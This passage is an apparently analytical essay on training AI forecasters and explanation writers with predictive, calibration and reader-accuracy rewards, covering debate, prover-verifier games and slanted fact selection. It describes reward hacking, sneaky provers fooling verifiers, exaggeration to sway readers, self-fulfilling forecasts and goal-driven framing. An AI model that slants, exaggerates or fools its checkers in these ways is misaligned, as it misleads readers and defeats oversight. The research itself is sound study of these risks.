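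Phan and colleagues suggest that imitating people's reasoning may teach a model more style than substance, because specifying how someone words an argument takes far more information than specifying the argument itself. Anyone worried about persuasion therefore has a reason to prefer predictive rewards, which don't directly train a model to copy a writer's rhetoric.

But the same paper shows that reasoning can end in the correct answer without supporting it. Phan and colleagues rejected one variant in which a helper model could see the right answer while it wrote. The helper learned to write ordinary-looking reasoning almost to the end and then paste in the answer, whether or not it followed. In another run, the reasoning shrank to nothing.

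### Rewards for long answers and for honest confidence

Tang and colleagues train language models to reason without an automatic marker, which can check a number but not a page of proof. Their method rewards reasoning according to the log probability the model then assigns to a reference answer, which can be any length. They tested it on instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models. On mathematical problems with short answers, it matched reinforcement learning that used an automatic marker, and with the largest model it did modestly better, reaching about 70 per cent on held-out problems.

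Tang and colleagues then used about 22,000 harder problems, at least 40 per cent of which had answers that the marker couldn't check. The new method made somewhat faster progress, especially on those answers. It also gave held-out reference proofs a higher probability than ordinary fine-tuning did, but they did not test whether the model could write correct proofs.

The probability of a reference answer depends partly on its wording. In these experiments, reinforcement learning with the marker made models more accurate without making the reference answers more probable, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Training a model to match a long reference text therefore also rewards it for matching the phrasing, and if the text is advocacy, the model may learn to write advocacy. Yes-or-no forecasts avoid this problem.

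In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state a confidence q along with its answer. Rewards based only on correctness or on the probability of a reference answer don't require this. Their reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of q.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best if it chooses the answer most likely to be right and reports its confidence honestly.

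The reward needs the correctness term when the model chooses its own answer. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that gives an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, and states that confidence, has an expected reward of −0.24. It could get the maximum reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. A logarithmic penalty creates the same problem even with the correctness term, because the expected reward for the honest answer is then 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, still less than 0. An estimator that receives its statement from somebody else can't exploit this, but a component that picks its own statements might.

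Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table shows the results when the model writes an analysis of uncertainty before stating its confidence, and when it doesn't. Calibration error is the average difference, across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, between that confidence and the share of answers that were right.

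| Reward in training | Uncertainty analysis | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness and Brier | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness and Brier | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward produced most of the improvement, with almost no loss of accuracy. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, accuracy was again nearly the same (72.7 per cent against 72.9), and calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

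Comparing the last two rows also comes close to measuring what an explanation contributes to a probability. Writing out the analysis improved the Brier score from 0.23 to 0.21 on the original task and from 0.26 to 0.21 on the other datasets. But the model was trained with the analysis, so some of the difference may come from the unfamiliar format of answering without it. Calibration was still far from good on unfamiliar subjects, where the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

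### Training on real forecasts

Forecasting is closer to what an estimator does, and forecasts can be scored against outcomes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. Some runs also used 100,000 synthetic questions. The model read headlines from before the forecast date, reasoned in writing and gave a probability. Its basic reward was the negative Brier score. They tested it on 1,265 later questions.

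| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a much larger reasoning model at the time, but neither came close to the market.

Training with a proper scoring rule didn't by itself guarantee honest probabilities. GRPO, the algorithm behind most of this work, has the model write several drafts for each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its standard form, it also divides the scores by the group's standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues found that this division made the model overconfident, with 39.3 per cent of its forecasts below 0.1 or above 0.9. Without the division, 7.9 per cent were that extreme.

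For example, suppose an event has a probability of 0.9, and the two drafts give it probabilities of 0.9 and 1.0. The second draft scores 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't. On average it scores 0.01 lower, as it should. But dividing by the standard deviation makes all these differences the same size. Since the overconfident draft scores higher nine times out of ten, training reinforces it.

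Some runs also produced gibberish or drifted between English and Chinese, so Turtel and colleagues penalized both, along with missing explanations. Their scoring system could also add a bonus for explanation quality, which brings back something like a reader's judgment, depending on how quality is scored. Penalizing gibberish carries little risk, but giving higher scores to thorough or assured explanations would reward the same features that made people overconfident in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

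In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer forecasting questions that weren't limited to yes or no, and to give its confidence in each answer. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date.

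Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards. Rewarding accuracy alone left the model so overconfident that it would have scored better by always stating zero confidence. The combined reward of Damani and colleagues fixed the overconfidence, but the model then answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40 per cent of the time. Under that reward, a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right, stated with 5 per cent confidence, earns 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, so the model gained little by guessing. Chandak and colleagues added another point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.0525 without changing the best confidence to state. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 per cent, and accuracy improved with no loss in the Brier-based score.

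On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, the final model had a better Brier-based score than OpenAI's much larger open model GPT-OSS-120B, although some larger models were more accurate. Its calibration also improved on tests of general knowledge and science unrelated to forecasting. Its long-range forecasts contradicted one another less, with a 44 per cent improvement on one measure of consistency. This consistency improved without being part of the reward, whereas Bengio and colleagues want training to enforce it directly.

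Work from 2026 mostly changes where the evidence and the score come from. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a model both to search for its own evidence and to forecast, and rewards it with one minus the Brier score. In *FutureWorld* (2026), Han, Zhang and colleagues also let models search, but each evening their system asks about events due the next day, stores the forecasts, and updates the model once the outcomes are known. Accuracy, probability scores and calibration improved over successive rounds for all three models they trained.

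Some newer systems are trained without waiting for the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats the current Polymarket price as the correct probability and rewards the model for matching it. Its models, with at most 7 billion parameters, beat Anthropic's larger Sonnet 3.5 (2024). But they also learn the market's mistakes. If traders put an event at 0.7 when the evidence supports 0.6, the model earns the most reward by reporting 0.7.

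*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains a forecasting agent with rewards from a rubric, a list of criteria for good work. Han and colleagues criticise another forecasting system for using rubrics, because rubrics leave a gap between what training rewards and accurate prediction. How much this gap matters for persuasion depends on the criteria. Giving a point for looking up how often similar events have happened rewards useful research, but giving one for a convincing argument is a reader-based reward, even if the grader is a program.

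In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) recommend that developers report which of a model's actions receive credit. For an estimator that explains its forecasts, the report should list any credit for the explanation separately from credit for the forecast.

### What a predictive reward does to persuasion

These results show that models can learn to reason usefully and state calibrated probabilities without anyone rating their reasoning, which answers one practical objection to leaving readers out of the reward. They don't establish whether the reasoning is safe to show people.

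One problem is what the models had learned before these experiments. Tang and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions, Turtel and colleagues with one trained on another model's reasoning, and Chandak and colleagues with one already trained to reason. Any of these models could have inherited habits that people had rewarded earlier. Damani and colleagues used a model without this additional training, but it had still learned from text that people wrote partly to persuade one another.

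Rewarding a model for accurate predictions doesn't discourage a persuasive habit that leaves the predictions unchanged. Suppose a model writes a vivid explanation 70 per cent of the time and a dry one 30 per cent, and both lead it to the same probability. Both earn the same reward, so after the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the model still writes vivid explanations 70 per cent of the time. A penalty for departing from the original model, which both Tang and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues used, would also help to preserve the habit.

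Predictive rewards discourage rhetoric that misleads the model itself. The model's probability depends on the reasoning it has just written, so misleading rhetoric can distort it. If the evidence supports 0.6 and a persuasive paragraph raises the model's estimate to 0.9, its expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.33, which lowers its expected reward.

But a person may react differently than the model does. If the paragraph leaves the model's estimate at 0.6 but moves the shipping clerk's to 0.9, the model receives no penalty.

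These papers mainly evaluate the models' answers and probabilities, not the beliefs of people who read the reasoning. Phan and colleagues say they did not formally evaluate the quality of the reasoning, and they warn that many users might take the mere presence of reasons as evidence that an answer is true. The closest evidence about readers is Wen and colleagues' control experiment, in which rewarding only correctness increased the acceptance of wrong answers much less than rewarding approval did. Training only for correctness can also make reasoning harder to read, which might make it less persuasive without making it more useful.

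A fair comparison would need three groups of readers who all see the same estimate. One group would read an explanation from the original model, another from a version trained on prediction, and the third from a version trained on approval. Without the first group, nobody could tell whether training on prediction had made the explanations less persuasive or just failed to make them more persuasive.

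### Past events and events still to come

Most of these methods score forecasts of events that happened before training. A model can't influence an election that is over, so training can't reward it for changing votes. This fits Bengio and colleagues' proposed ban on rewarding consequences, as long as developers also use past data to choose between versions of the model.

Questions about past events may leak their answers. More than 40 per cent of the questions Chandak and colleagues selected contained the answer in their own text, and training without removing these leaks made the model worse at forecasting. They also restricted the model to articles published at least a month before each question's resolution date. Turtel and colleagues used another model to flag test questions whose news stories revealed too much. Leaks matter for explanations too, because training then rewards reasoning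 that repeats a known result, even if the argument around it is poor.

Live forecasting prevents leaks, since nobody knows the outcome yet. It also allows forecasts to influence the outcome if people see them in time to act. Many of the questions in *FutureWorld* carry little risk of this, such as one about the next day's highest temperature in Dallas, which no explanation will change. But an explanation could affect an election, a bank run or a strike.

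How the algorithm compares drafts then matters. In the dockworkers' vote, the probability of acceptance was 0.5 after a dry explanation and 0.8 after a stirring one. If the system writes one draft per question and compares its score with the usual score for such questions, the stirring draft does better on average.

Now suppose the system writes both drafts, releases one, and scores both against the same vote. If it releases the stirring draft, that draft scores better than the dry one by 0.09 on average. If it releases the dry one, the stirring draft's forecast of 0.8 is too high, and the stirring draft scores worse by 0.09 on average. When the system releases each equally often, the two effects cancel. But if it starts out releasing the stirring draft more often, training reinforces that choice, and the forecasts become self-fulfilling.

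Keeping every forecast private until its outcome is known removes the incentive under either scheme. *FutureWorld*'s forecasts would then work much like the unread answers that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed for oracles, with a one-day wait.

Scoring a model against market prices needs extra care because prices reflect traders' beliefs, which the model's explanation can change. Suppose the model publishes a forecast of 0.7 when the market price is 0.5, and its explanation persuades traders to move the price to 0.6. The model's squared error against the market price falls from 0.04 to 0.01, although the event is no more likely than before. The 2026 experiment with Polymarket prices avoids this problem as long as the prices in its dataset predate the model's forecasts.

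## Rewarding the reader's accuracy instead of the reader's approval

Predictive rewards don't account for readers' mistakes. To account for them, a trainer has to bring a reader back into training, which can go badly, as models trained on approval show. Instead of asking for approval, she can ask the reader for a forecast and score it against the truth, or have the reader judge between explanations that argue for opposite conclusions. She can also freeze the estimator and let readers train only a separate component that puts the estimator's reasons into words.

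### Scoring the reader's forecast

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to write paragraphs that help a reader make good forecasts. The reader asks for a paragraph about a topic and later gets a question on it. She assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the right one. The reward is −0.11 if she gave it 0.9, but −2.30 if she gave it only 0.1 because the paragraph presented a wrong answer as certain. This is the logarithmic score applied to the reader instead of the model, so the average reward is highest when her probabilities match how often each answer is right.

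The model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, first had to learn to express doubt. Band and colleagues sampled eight paragraphs for each request and had Claude 2, a larger model, merge them into one summary that stated a confidence in each claim based on how many of the paragraphs included it. They then trained the Llama model to imitate the summaries.

Reinforcement learning used the reader's score only after this. Collecting a human forecast for every paragraph would have been expensive, so Band and colleagues had Claude play the reader on a sample of paragraphs and trained two networks to imitate its forecasts. One network listed the answers that a paragraph suggested, and the other gave each answer a probability. These probabilities didn't automatically add up to one, so the reward included a penalty when they didn't. Without the penalty, the model might have scored well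 by getting the second network to give several answers probabilities near one.

The table compares the result with a model trained, also with reinforcement learning, to write paragraphs containing the right answer. People read the trivia paragraphs, and Claude judged the other two columns.

| Training | Readers' accuracy, trivia | Calibration error, trivia | Calibration error, science exams | Calibration error, claims in biographies |
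|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the right answer | 59.6% | 0.404 | 0.439 | 0.601 |
| Imitating the summaries | 57.4% | 0.163 | 0.313 | 0.301 |
| Imitation, then the reader's score | 60.1% | 0.116 | 0.213 | 0.266 |

The comparison model rarely expressed doubt, so people treated almost everything it wrote as certain. Its calibration error of 0.404 is the share of questions they got wrong. On trivia, most of the improvement came from training the model to imitate the summaries, before the reward included the reader's score. That score contributed more on science exams, which the model had not trained on.

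### Rewarding acceptance of right answers

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a simpler signal, whether a listener accepts or rejects an answer. A speaker model gave ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a listener model judged how acceptable each reply sounded. The listener's prior knowledge influenced its judgments, so the researchers removed the answer from each reply and left only the speaker's phrasing.

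They then ranked the replies to each question. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected tied for first, followed by right answers that it rejected, and then wrong answers that it accepted. Training made the speaker more likely to write the higher-ranked reply of each pair.

Five human annotators then judged answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. They accepted 32 of the original model's 42 wrong answers (76 per cent) and 17 of the trained model's 41 (41 per cent), counting any refusals to answer as wrong. Approval training, by contrast, raised this rate in every comparison by Wen and colleagues. The annotators accepted almost as many right answers after training (30 out of 37) as before (31 out of 37). Some of the improvement may come from refusals, since in a separate test the trained model declined to answer about 25 per cent of the questions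 and the original model less than 1 per cent.

The speaker also learned to sound authoritative when it was right. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December, claimed 100 per cent confidence and added "Duh." A reader who accepts the answer because of its tone has a true belief but no reason she can check. The tone helps her only on subjects where the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. There is some evidence that the training carries over to other questions. The model's truthfulness score on questions about common misconceptions rose from 0.27 to 0.55, compared with 0.39 after training on correctness alone.

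A reward for acceptance conveys much less information than a reward for the reader's probability. Suppose a trainer turned the ranking of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues into scores of 1, 0 and −1. An answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right would earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average if accepted and 0.3 if rejected. The best reply is therefore one that every listener accepts, just as it would be at 99 per cent. Whenever the chance is above two thirds, the speaker gains nothing by mentioning that the answer might be wrong.

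### A reader who moves half as far

Scoring the reader's probability avoids this problem but creates another when readers don't take the explanation at face value. A proper scoring rule guarantees that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their honest probability. Here the reader makes the forecast and the model only writes the explanation, so the rule doesn't guarantee that an honest explanation scores best.

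Suppose the clerk starts at even odds and always moves only halfway to the estimator's probability, measured in log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and the odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, so if the estimator gives 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1, she ends at 2 to 1, or 0.67. To bring her to 4 to 1, the estimator has to give 16 to 1, which is 0.94.

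| Probability the evidence supports | Her belief after an honest report | Report that brings her to the right belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

When the evidence supports 0.8, the reader's expected logarithmic score is −0.544 after the honest report and −0.500 after the exaggerated report of 0.94, so training on her score favours exaggeration. If the design prints the estimator's true number beside the explanation, the exaggeration has to come from the explanation instead, perhaps through a vivid anecdote or a missing caveat.

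This exaggeration can be defended only for a single reader whose habits never change. The clerk then ends up with the right belief, and a doctor who knows that a patient discounts every warning may reasonably speak more sharply to him. But if the clerk notices the exaggeration and starts moving only a quarter as far, the best report becomes 0.996. She would then be right to distrust the report, and a colleague who took it literally would be badly misled.

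With a mixed audience, the exaggeration can mislead everyone a little. Suppose half the readers take reports literally and the rest move half as far. When the evidence supports 0.8, the single report with the best average score is about 0.85. The literal readers then believe 0.85 and the sceptical ones 0.70.

Some readers overreact instead. A reader who moves twice as far in log odds as she should goes from even odds to 0.94 after an honest estimate of 0.8. The reward is then highest when the estimator understates its estimate as 0.67, which moves her to 0.8. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, who trusted long explanations too much, might be closer to this reader. Whether the reward favors overstatement or understatement depends on the reader, so a trainer can't know it in advance.

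### Literal readers and imitation readers

Band and colleagues largely avoided this problem by telling their human readers to take each paragraph literally and ignore what they already knew. If a reader adopts the stated 0.8 as her own forecast, exaggerating to her gains nothing. But scoring a perfectly literal reader's forecast is nearly the same as scoring the probability stated in the text, which Damani and colleagues did without a reader. The results therefore show that people can extract well-calibrated forecasts from the paragraphs, but they provide little evidence about what people would believe if they brought their own doubts and knowledge.

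The choice of readers also favoured a literal reading. Of 117 candidates, 32 gave the expected response to a test example, and the best 15 went on to the main study. Band and colleagues later dropped five whose agreement with Claude had fallen sharply. This is a sensible way to remove careless workers, but it could also remove careful ones who interpret "fairly sure" differently from Claude.

Even so, people and Claude often differed over how much confidence the final model's paragraphs conveyed. Their estimates correlated at 0.63, compared with 0.89 between two people. So people agreed fairly well about what the text meant, and Claude, as the simulated reader, partly misread it.

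This difference matters more once training exploits it. Suppose the imitation reader moves half as far as it is told, but real people take reports literally. Training on the imitation reader's score then favours a report of 0.94 when the evidence supports 0.8, and people believe 0.94. Their expected logarithmic score is −0.62, worse than the −0.54 that a sceptical reader would get from an honest report. Band and colleagues limited how far the model could drift from its starting point to reduce this kind of over-optimization.

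The listener in *LACIE* also differed from people, though less harmfully. After the model was trained, the listener accepted 55 per cent of its right answers, down from 76, but human annotators showed no comparable drop. The simulated listener therefore made the training look more harmful than it was. Other errors may do more damage, and a trainer can find them only by testing the finished model on people.

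### Would LawZero's rule allow it?

LawZero's training rule, Requirement 3.36, doesn't mention rewards for a reader's accuracy, so applying it to them requires inference. Read literally, the rule prohibits them, because the clerk's forecast is a consequence of releasing the estimator's answer, just as her rating would be. The same is true if an imitation reader replaces her.

Rewarding the estimator when its readers are right still favours a particular outcome, because people being right is a state of the world, and the estimator would learn to choose its words to bring it about. Bengio and colleagues would let an estimator learn to predict what the clerk would believe after reading a given paragraph, but would not let training favour the paragraph because of what the clerk would believe.

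The stricter reading matters in practice. An estimator trained on readers' forecasts acquires a preference that is persuasive by definition, even though it aims at the truth. When answers are on record, scoring the forecasts keeps that aim in place. Latent statements, such as those about what the harbour master privately intends, have no recorded answers to score against. The estimator would still have learned to manage its readers' beliefs, but training would not have tested whether it leads them to the truth on these statements.

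The trivia questions in both experiments also had answers that no explanation could change. But a stirring explanation can sway the dockworkers' vote and so make it easier to forecast. If the trainer scores readers on events they can influence, she again rewards steering the outcome, this time through the reader's forecast instead of the estimator's.

### Two advocates and one judge

A trainer could also accept that explanations will persuade and make them compete. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) offers the strongest evidence that persuasive pressure can help, since more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers. Each debater argues for its assigned answer over multiple rounds. In some debates, the debaters swap answers so that the order of the answers can't decide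 the result.

The earlier example of drafts with merit and appeal shows how better persuaders can produce more accurate verdicts. Each draft's score has a standard deviation of about 2.24, mostly because of variation in appeal. Suppose that drafts for the true answer score 2 points higher on average than drafts for the false one, because the evidence favours them. The judge chooses the side with the higher score.

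If each side submits one random draft, luck in the drafting often outweighs the 2 points, and the judge is right 74 per cent of the time. If each side submits the best of 16 drafts, both arguments are much more appealing, but their appeal varies less because the best of 16 is rarely poor. Luck then outweighs the 2 points less often, and the judge is right 88 per cent of the time.

Without an opponent, a single adviser argues for an answer assigned by a coin toss, and the judge accepts any argument that scores above a fixed threshold, midway between the average scores of drafts for true and false answers. If the adviser submits one random draft, the judge is right 67 per cent of the time. If it submits the best of 16, she accepts nearly everything and is right 50 per cent of the time. She could raise the threshold and be right about 80 per cent of the time, but only if she knew how strictly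 the adviser had selected its drafts. In a debate she doesn't need to know this, because the other side has selected just as strictly.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared these two arrangements, calling the single adviser a consultant. Earlier experiments had used only tasks in which the debaters could see a text containing the answer and the judge couldn't. The researchers added mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, and used weaker language models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when they assigned the consultant's answer at random.

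However, the random assignment makes the consultant easy for debate to beat. In a choice between two answers, a consultant assigned this way argues for the wrong one half the time, whereas a good estimator would usually explain a conclusion it had reached from the evidence. If the estimator were right 95 per cent of the time, a judge who always believed it would do better than the judge in the debate above, who was right 88 per cent of the time. The advantage of debate therefore shrinks as the single adviser becomes more reliable, but debate offers protection when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is.

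The calculation also depends on the true answer being easier to argue for. If drafts for the false answer score 2 points higher instead, perhaps because the truth takes a long technical argument, then selecting the best of 16 lowers the judge's accuracy from 26 per cent to 12. Debate amplifies the advantage of whichever answer is easier to argue for. The true answer would tend to have that advantage with a judge who could look up quoted passages, but might not with one who couldn't follow the evidence at all.

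Judges also tend to favour their own beliefs, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats as a challenge for scalable oversight, the attempt to have weaker systems reliably supervise stronger ones. If the judge in the example already favours the false answer and adds 3 points to any argument for it, this outweighs the 2 points from the evidence, and stricter selection lowers her accuracy from 38 per cent to 27 per cent.

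The natural version for a probability estimator would have one component argue that the harbour will reopen and another argue that it won't, and the clerk would then give her own probability. Both components would learn to persuade her, and only the balance between them would protect her. If a developer later released just one of them to save time or screen space, she would be left with the consultant and no opposing argument.

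### Explanations that a weak checker can follow

Training that leaves out readers and rewards only right answers does not encourage a model to make its reasoning easy to follow. For example, the model in Wen and colleagues' control experiment gave unconvincing arguments, and some of Turtel and colleagues' runs produced gibberish. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this loss of legibility, their term for how clear and easy to check reasoning is.

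Their method trains three kinds of model in turn. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that fool it. The verifier then trains on the new solutions and becomes harder to fool, and the cycle repeats. A confident tone alone should stop convincing the verifier after a few rounds, since the sneaky prover can adopt it as easily as the helpful one. The helpful prover is then left with features that are hard to fake in an incorrect solution, such as steps that a small model can check.

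During training, the helpful prover, whose reward required a correct answer, became more accurate, and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, which suggests that text written for a small verifier is easier for people too. But they became more likely to miss mistakes in solutions from the sneaky prover, whose reward did not require a correct answer.

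Someone must therefore know the right answers. This is easy for school mathematics, but an estimator gives probabilities for statements whose truth may never be known. For those statements, nobody could tell whether a prover had been helpful or sneaky. A developer might train on solved problems and hope that the prover still writes checkable explanations for unsolved ones.

Rewarding legibility is also likely to reduce accuracy somewhat. A correct solution that is too hard for the verifier gets little reward, so the helpful prover does better with problems and methods that a small model can follow. An estimator would lose accuracy on exactly the questions where its reasoning goes beyond what its readers could have worked out. A developer may accept this loss in an explanation but not in the estimate itself, which is a reason to separate the two.

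### A separate component for presenting the reasons

Suppose a developer finishes training the estimator, freezes it, and trains a second model, the presenter, to put the estimator's reasons into words for readers. The presenter receives the estimator's probability for the harbour reopening, 0.54, along with its latent statements and their probabilities, and turns them into a paragraph for the clerk. Training on her reaction can change only the presenter. The estimate stays at 0.54, so anything else that uses it, such as a safety check on the system's actions, still gets the same number.

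This improves on rewarding the estimator directly. It also differs from training LawZero's Explainer on readers' ratings, because the Explainer proposes statements that feed into the prediction, while the presenter starts work only after the prediction is complete. LawZero's framework allows for such a component. Bengio and colleagues note that the code around their estimator may call on an untrusted agentic model, so the whole system can pursue goals even if the estimator doesn't. But they say their argument doesn't address the safety of agentic systems built on top of the estimator, so their theorem would not cover a presenter trained on readers.

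If the presenter is trained on readers' approval, the pressure to persuade only moves from the estimator to the presenter, and all the earlier calculations about choosing the most appealing of 16 drafts still apply. The clerk might see an honest estimate of 0.54 on the screen and still come away believing 0.7 because of the paragraph below it, and no test of the estimator would detect the problem.

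The developer could instead score the clerk's forecast against the outcome, as Band and colleagues did. This rewards the presenter for correcting the estimator. If the estimator says 0.9 on questions where 0.7 would be more accurate, the presenter gets more reward by making readers less confident, and its wording becomes a second, unstated estimate. Scoring the clerk's forecast against the frozen estimate would prevent this, and would also work for latent statements because it doesn't need an outcome. But the presenter would then pass on the estimator's errors, and if the clerk moved her forecast only half as far as the presentation suggested, exaggeration would still increase the presenter's reward.

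The trainer could remove that last incentive by asking her what the estimator's probability is, and what it would be if some detail were different, rather than what she believes. In the harbour example, the estimator gives 0.6 if divers have removed the barge and 0.3 if they haven't. A clerk who understood the explanation should be able to guess both numbers, even if she doubts them. If the presenter had only convinced her that the harbour will reopen, she might guess 0.8 in both cases, for a total squared error of 0.29. Her scepticism about the estimator would no longer affect the score, so the presenter would gain nothing by exaggerating to overcome it.

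This rewards the presenter for being understood, which is most of what people want from an explanation, but the trainer has to choose the questions. If she asks only about the barge, the presenter can earn full marks with an accurate paragraph about the barge and has no reason to mention the tide, the damaged crane or anything else the estimator took into account.

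## True statements chosen to slant the reader's judgement

An explanation is slanted if its selection of facts or its wording shifts the reader's belief further than the full evidence warrants. For example, an explanation of the harbour forecast can describe the barge accurately but leave out the tide and the damaged crane. Every sentence may be true, and the clerk may still form the wrong belief.

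### Three facts out of ten

Suppose ten facts bear on whether the harbour will reopen by Monday. Five of them each double the odds of reopening, and the other five each halve the odds. Each fact has the same effect whatever the others are. Starting from even odds, all ten together give odds of 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1, so the estimator correctly reports a probability of 0.5.

Now suppose the explanation has room for three facts, and all three are favourable. A reader who takes them for the whole case ends up at odds of 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. Five favourable facts would take her to 32 to 1, or 0.97. She can check each fact in the harbour records and find that it is true.

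The 0.5 printed beside the explanation partly protects the reader from its slant. But the reasons all point one way, so she might well conclude that the estimator is too cautious. If she averages the estimator's 0.5 with her own estimate from the facts, in log-odds, she ends up at 0.74.

A consistency check has nothing to object to. The estimator has all ten facts in its context x, and displaying a selection z doesn't remove the others, so

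P(y | x, z) = P(y | x) = 0.5.

Each displayed fact also correctly gets a probability of 1. Three unfavourable facts would produce the same numbers and therefore the same score. The same is true of uncertain latent statements.

Bengio and colleagues expect the consistency constraints to catch reasoning that doesn't support its conclusion, but here the estimator's conclusion is the correct 0.5. The reader's belief is wrong, but it isn't part of the score.

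### Estimating from the displayed statements alone

A sharper test would be to ask the estimator the same question again, giving it only the displayed statements and what the reader already knows. If this restricted estimate is far from the full estimate, the selection is slanted. The table shows the results of this test for the ten facts, where the full estimate is 0.5.

| Displayed facts | Restricted estimate | Factor by which the odds differ |
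|---|---|---|
| Five for | 0.97 | 32 |
| Three for | 0.89 | 8 |
| Three for, one against | 0.80 | 4 |
| Two for, two against | 0.50 | 1 |
| All ten | 0.50 | 1 |
| None | 0.50 | 1 |

An empty explanation passes, so a developer would need another rule to make explanations informative, such as always including the strongest fact on each side. Three equally strong facts can never pass exactly, and the closest they come is 0.67 or 0.33.

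A developer could probably train on this gap without violating Requirement 3.36, LawZero's ban on rewarding consequences. The restricted estimate is a probability about the harbour based on less evidence, and it doesn't involve predicting what the clerk will think. This is an inference, since Bengio and colleagues don't propose the test.

One extra estimate per explanation takes little compute. Searching for a balanced selection can take much more, because there are 210 ways to choose four facts from ten and nearly four million ways to choose four from a hundred. A harder problem is keeping the estimator from using the omitted facts. If the ten facts arrive with the question, the system can leave out seven of them. But if the estimator learned them in training, all ten can still affect its estimate when the query mentions only three, so the restricted estimate stays near 0.5 and the slant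 goes undetected.

A developer could avoid this by training another estimator without those records, which would be expensive. She could also have the existing one predict what a person who had seen only the three facts would believe. Training on that prediction would break Requirement 3.36 because it is about a reader, but the Scaffold, the code that determines what to release, could still use it as an openly stated check.

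### Order, emphasis and tone

The test considers only the literal content of statements, so it misses anything that depends on how the explanation presents them. Recent measurements suggest that this gap is serious.

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios for *JANUS* in which an institution informs someone who has a decision to make, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each scenario had six facts that counted as true, three favouring the institution's goal and three against it. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once as neutral decision support and once in a role with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The instructions included the goal, but no request for deception and no means of achieving the goal.

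The goal hardly affected which facts the models included, shifting the balance between favourable and adverse facts by an average of about one fact in every fifty scenarios. But the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the adverse one rose by 11 percentage points. Framing changed most. A judge model scored each mention of a fact as 1 if its wording favoured the goal, −1 if it worked against the goal and 0 if it was neutral, and the average score rose by 0.20. For example, calling a maximum cost "just $8,900" would count as favourable framing, although the figure is correct.

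GPT-5.4 showed no shift in selection, but its framing score rose by 0.20. Letting a model reason before it answered didn't reliably reduce distortion. DeepSeek v4's framing score rose by 0.30 with reasoning and 0.17 without it, but the largest Qwen3 model distorted slightly less overall when it reasoned.

A test of the displayed statements alone would therefore have passed most of these summaries. But six facts fit easily into a short summary, so the models had little need to drop any. An estimator with hundreds of relevant facts has to leave most of them out, so selection could matter much more. The models had also been given a goal, which a neutral estimator wouldn't have, and the scores measure the texts rather than what readers came to believe.

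The effect on a reader could still be large. Suppose the harbour explanation includes all ten facts but softens the five unfavourable ones, so that the reader gives each half its proper weight in log-odds. The restricted estimate stays at 0.5, but the reader ends up at about 5.7 to 1, or 0.85, nearly as far off as if she had seen only the three favourable facts.

Changing a single verb can soften a claim. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which attributes unfaithful handling of documents to alignment training, has a category for outputs that keep a document's claim but change "confirmed" to "suggests" or add a word like "supposedly". An auditor who checked only whether the claim was present would miss the change.

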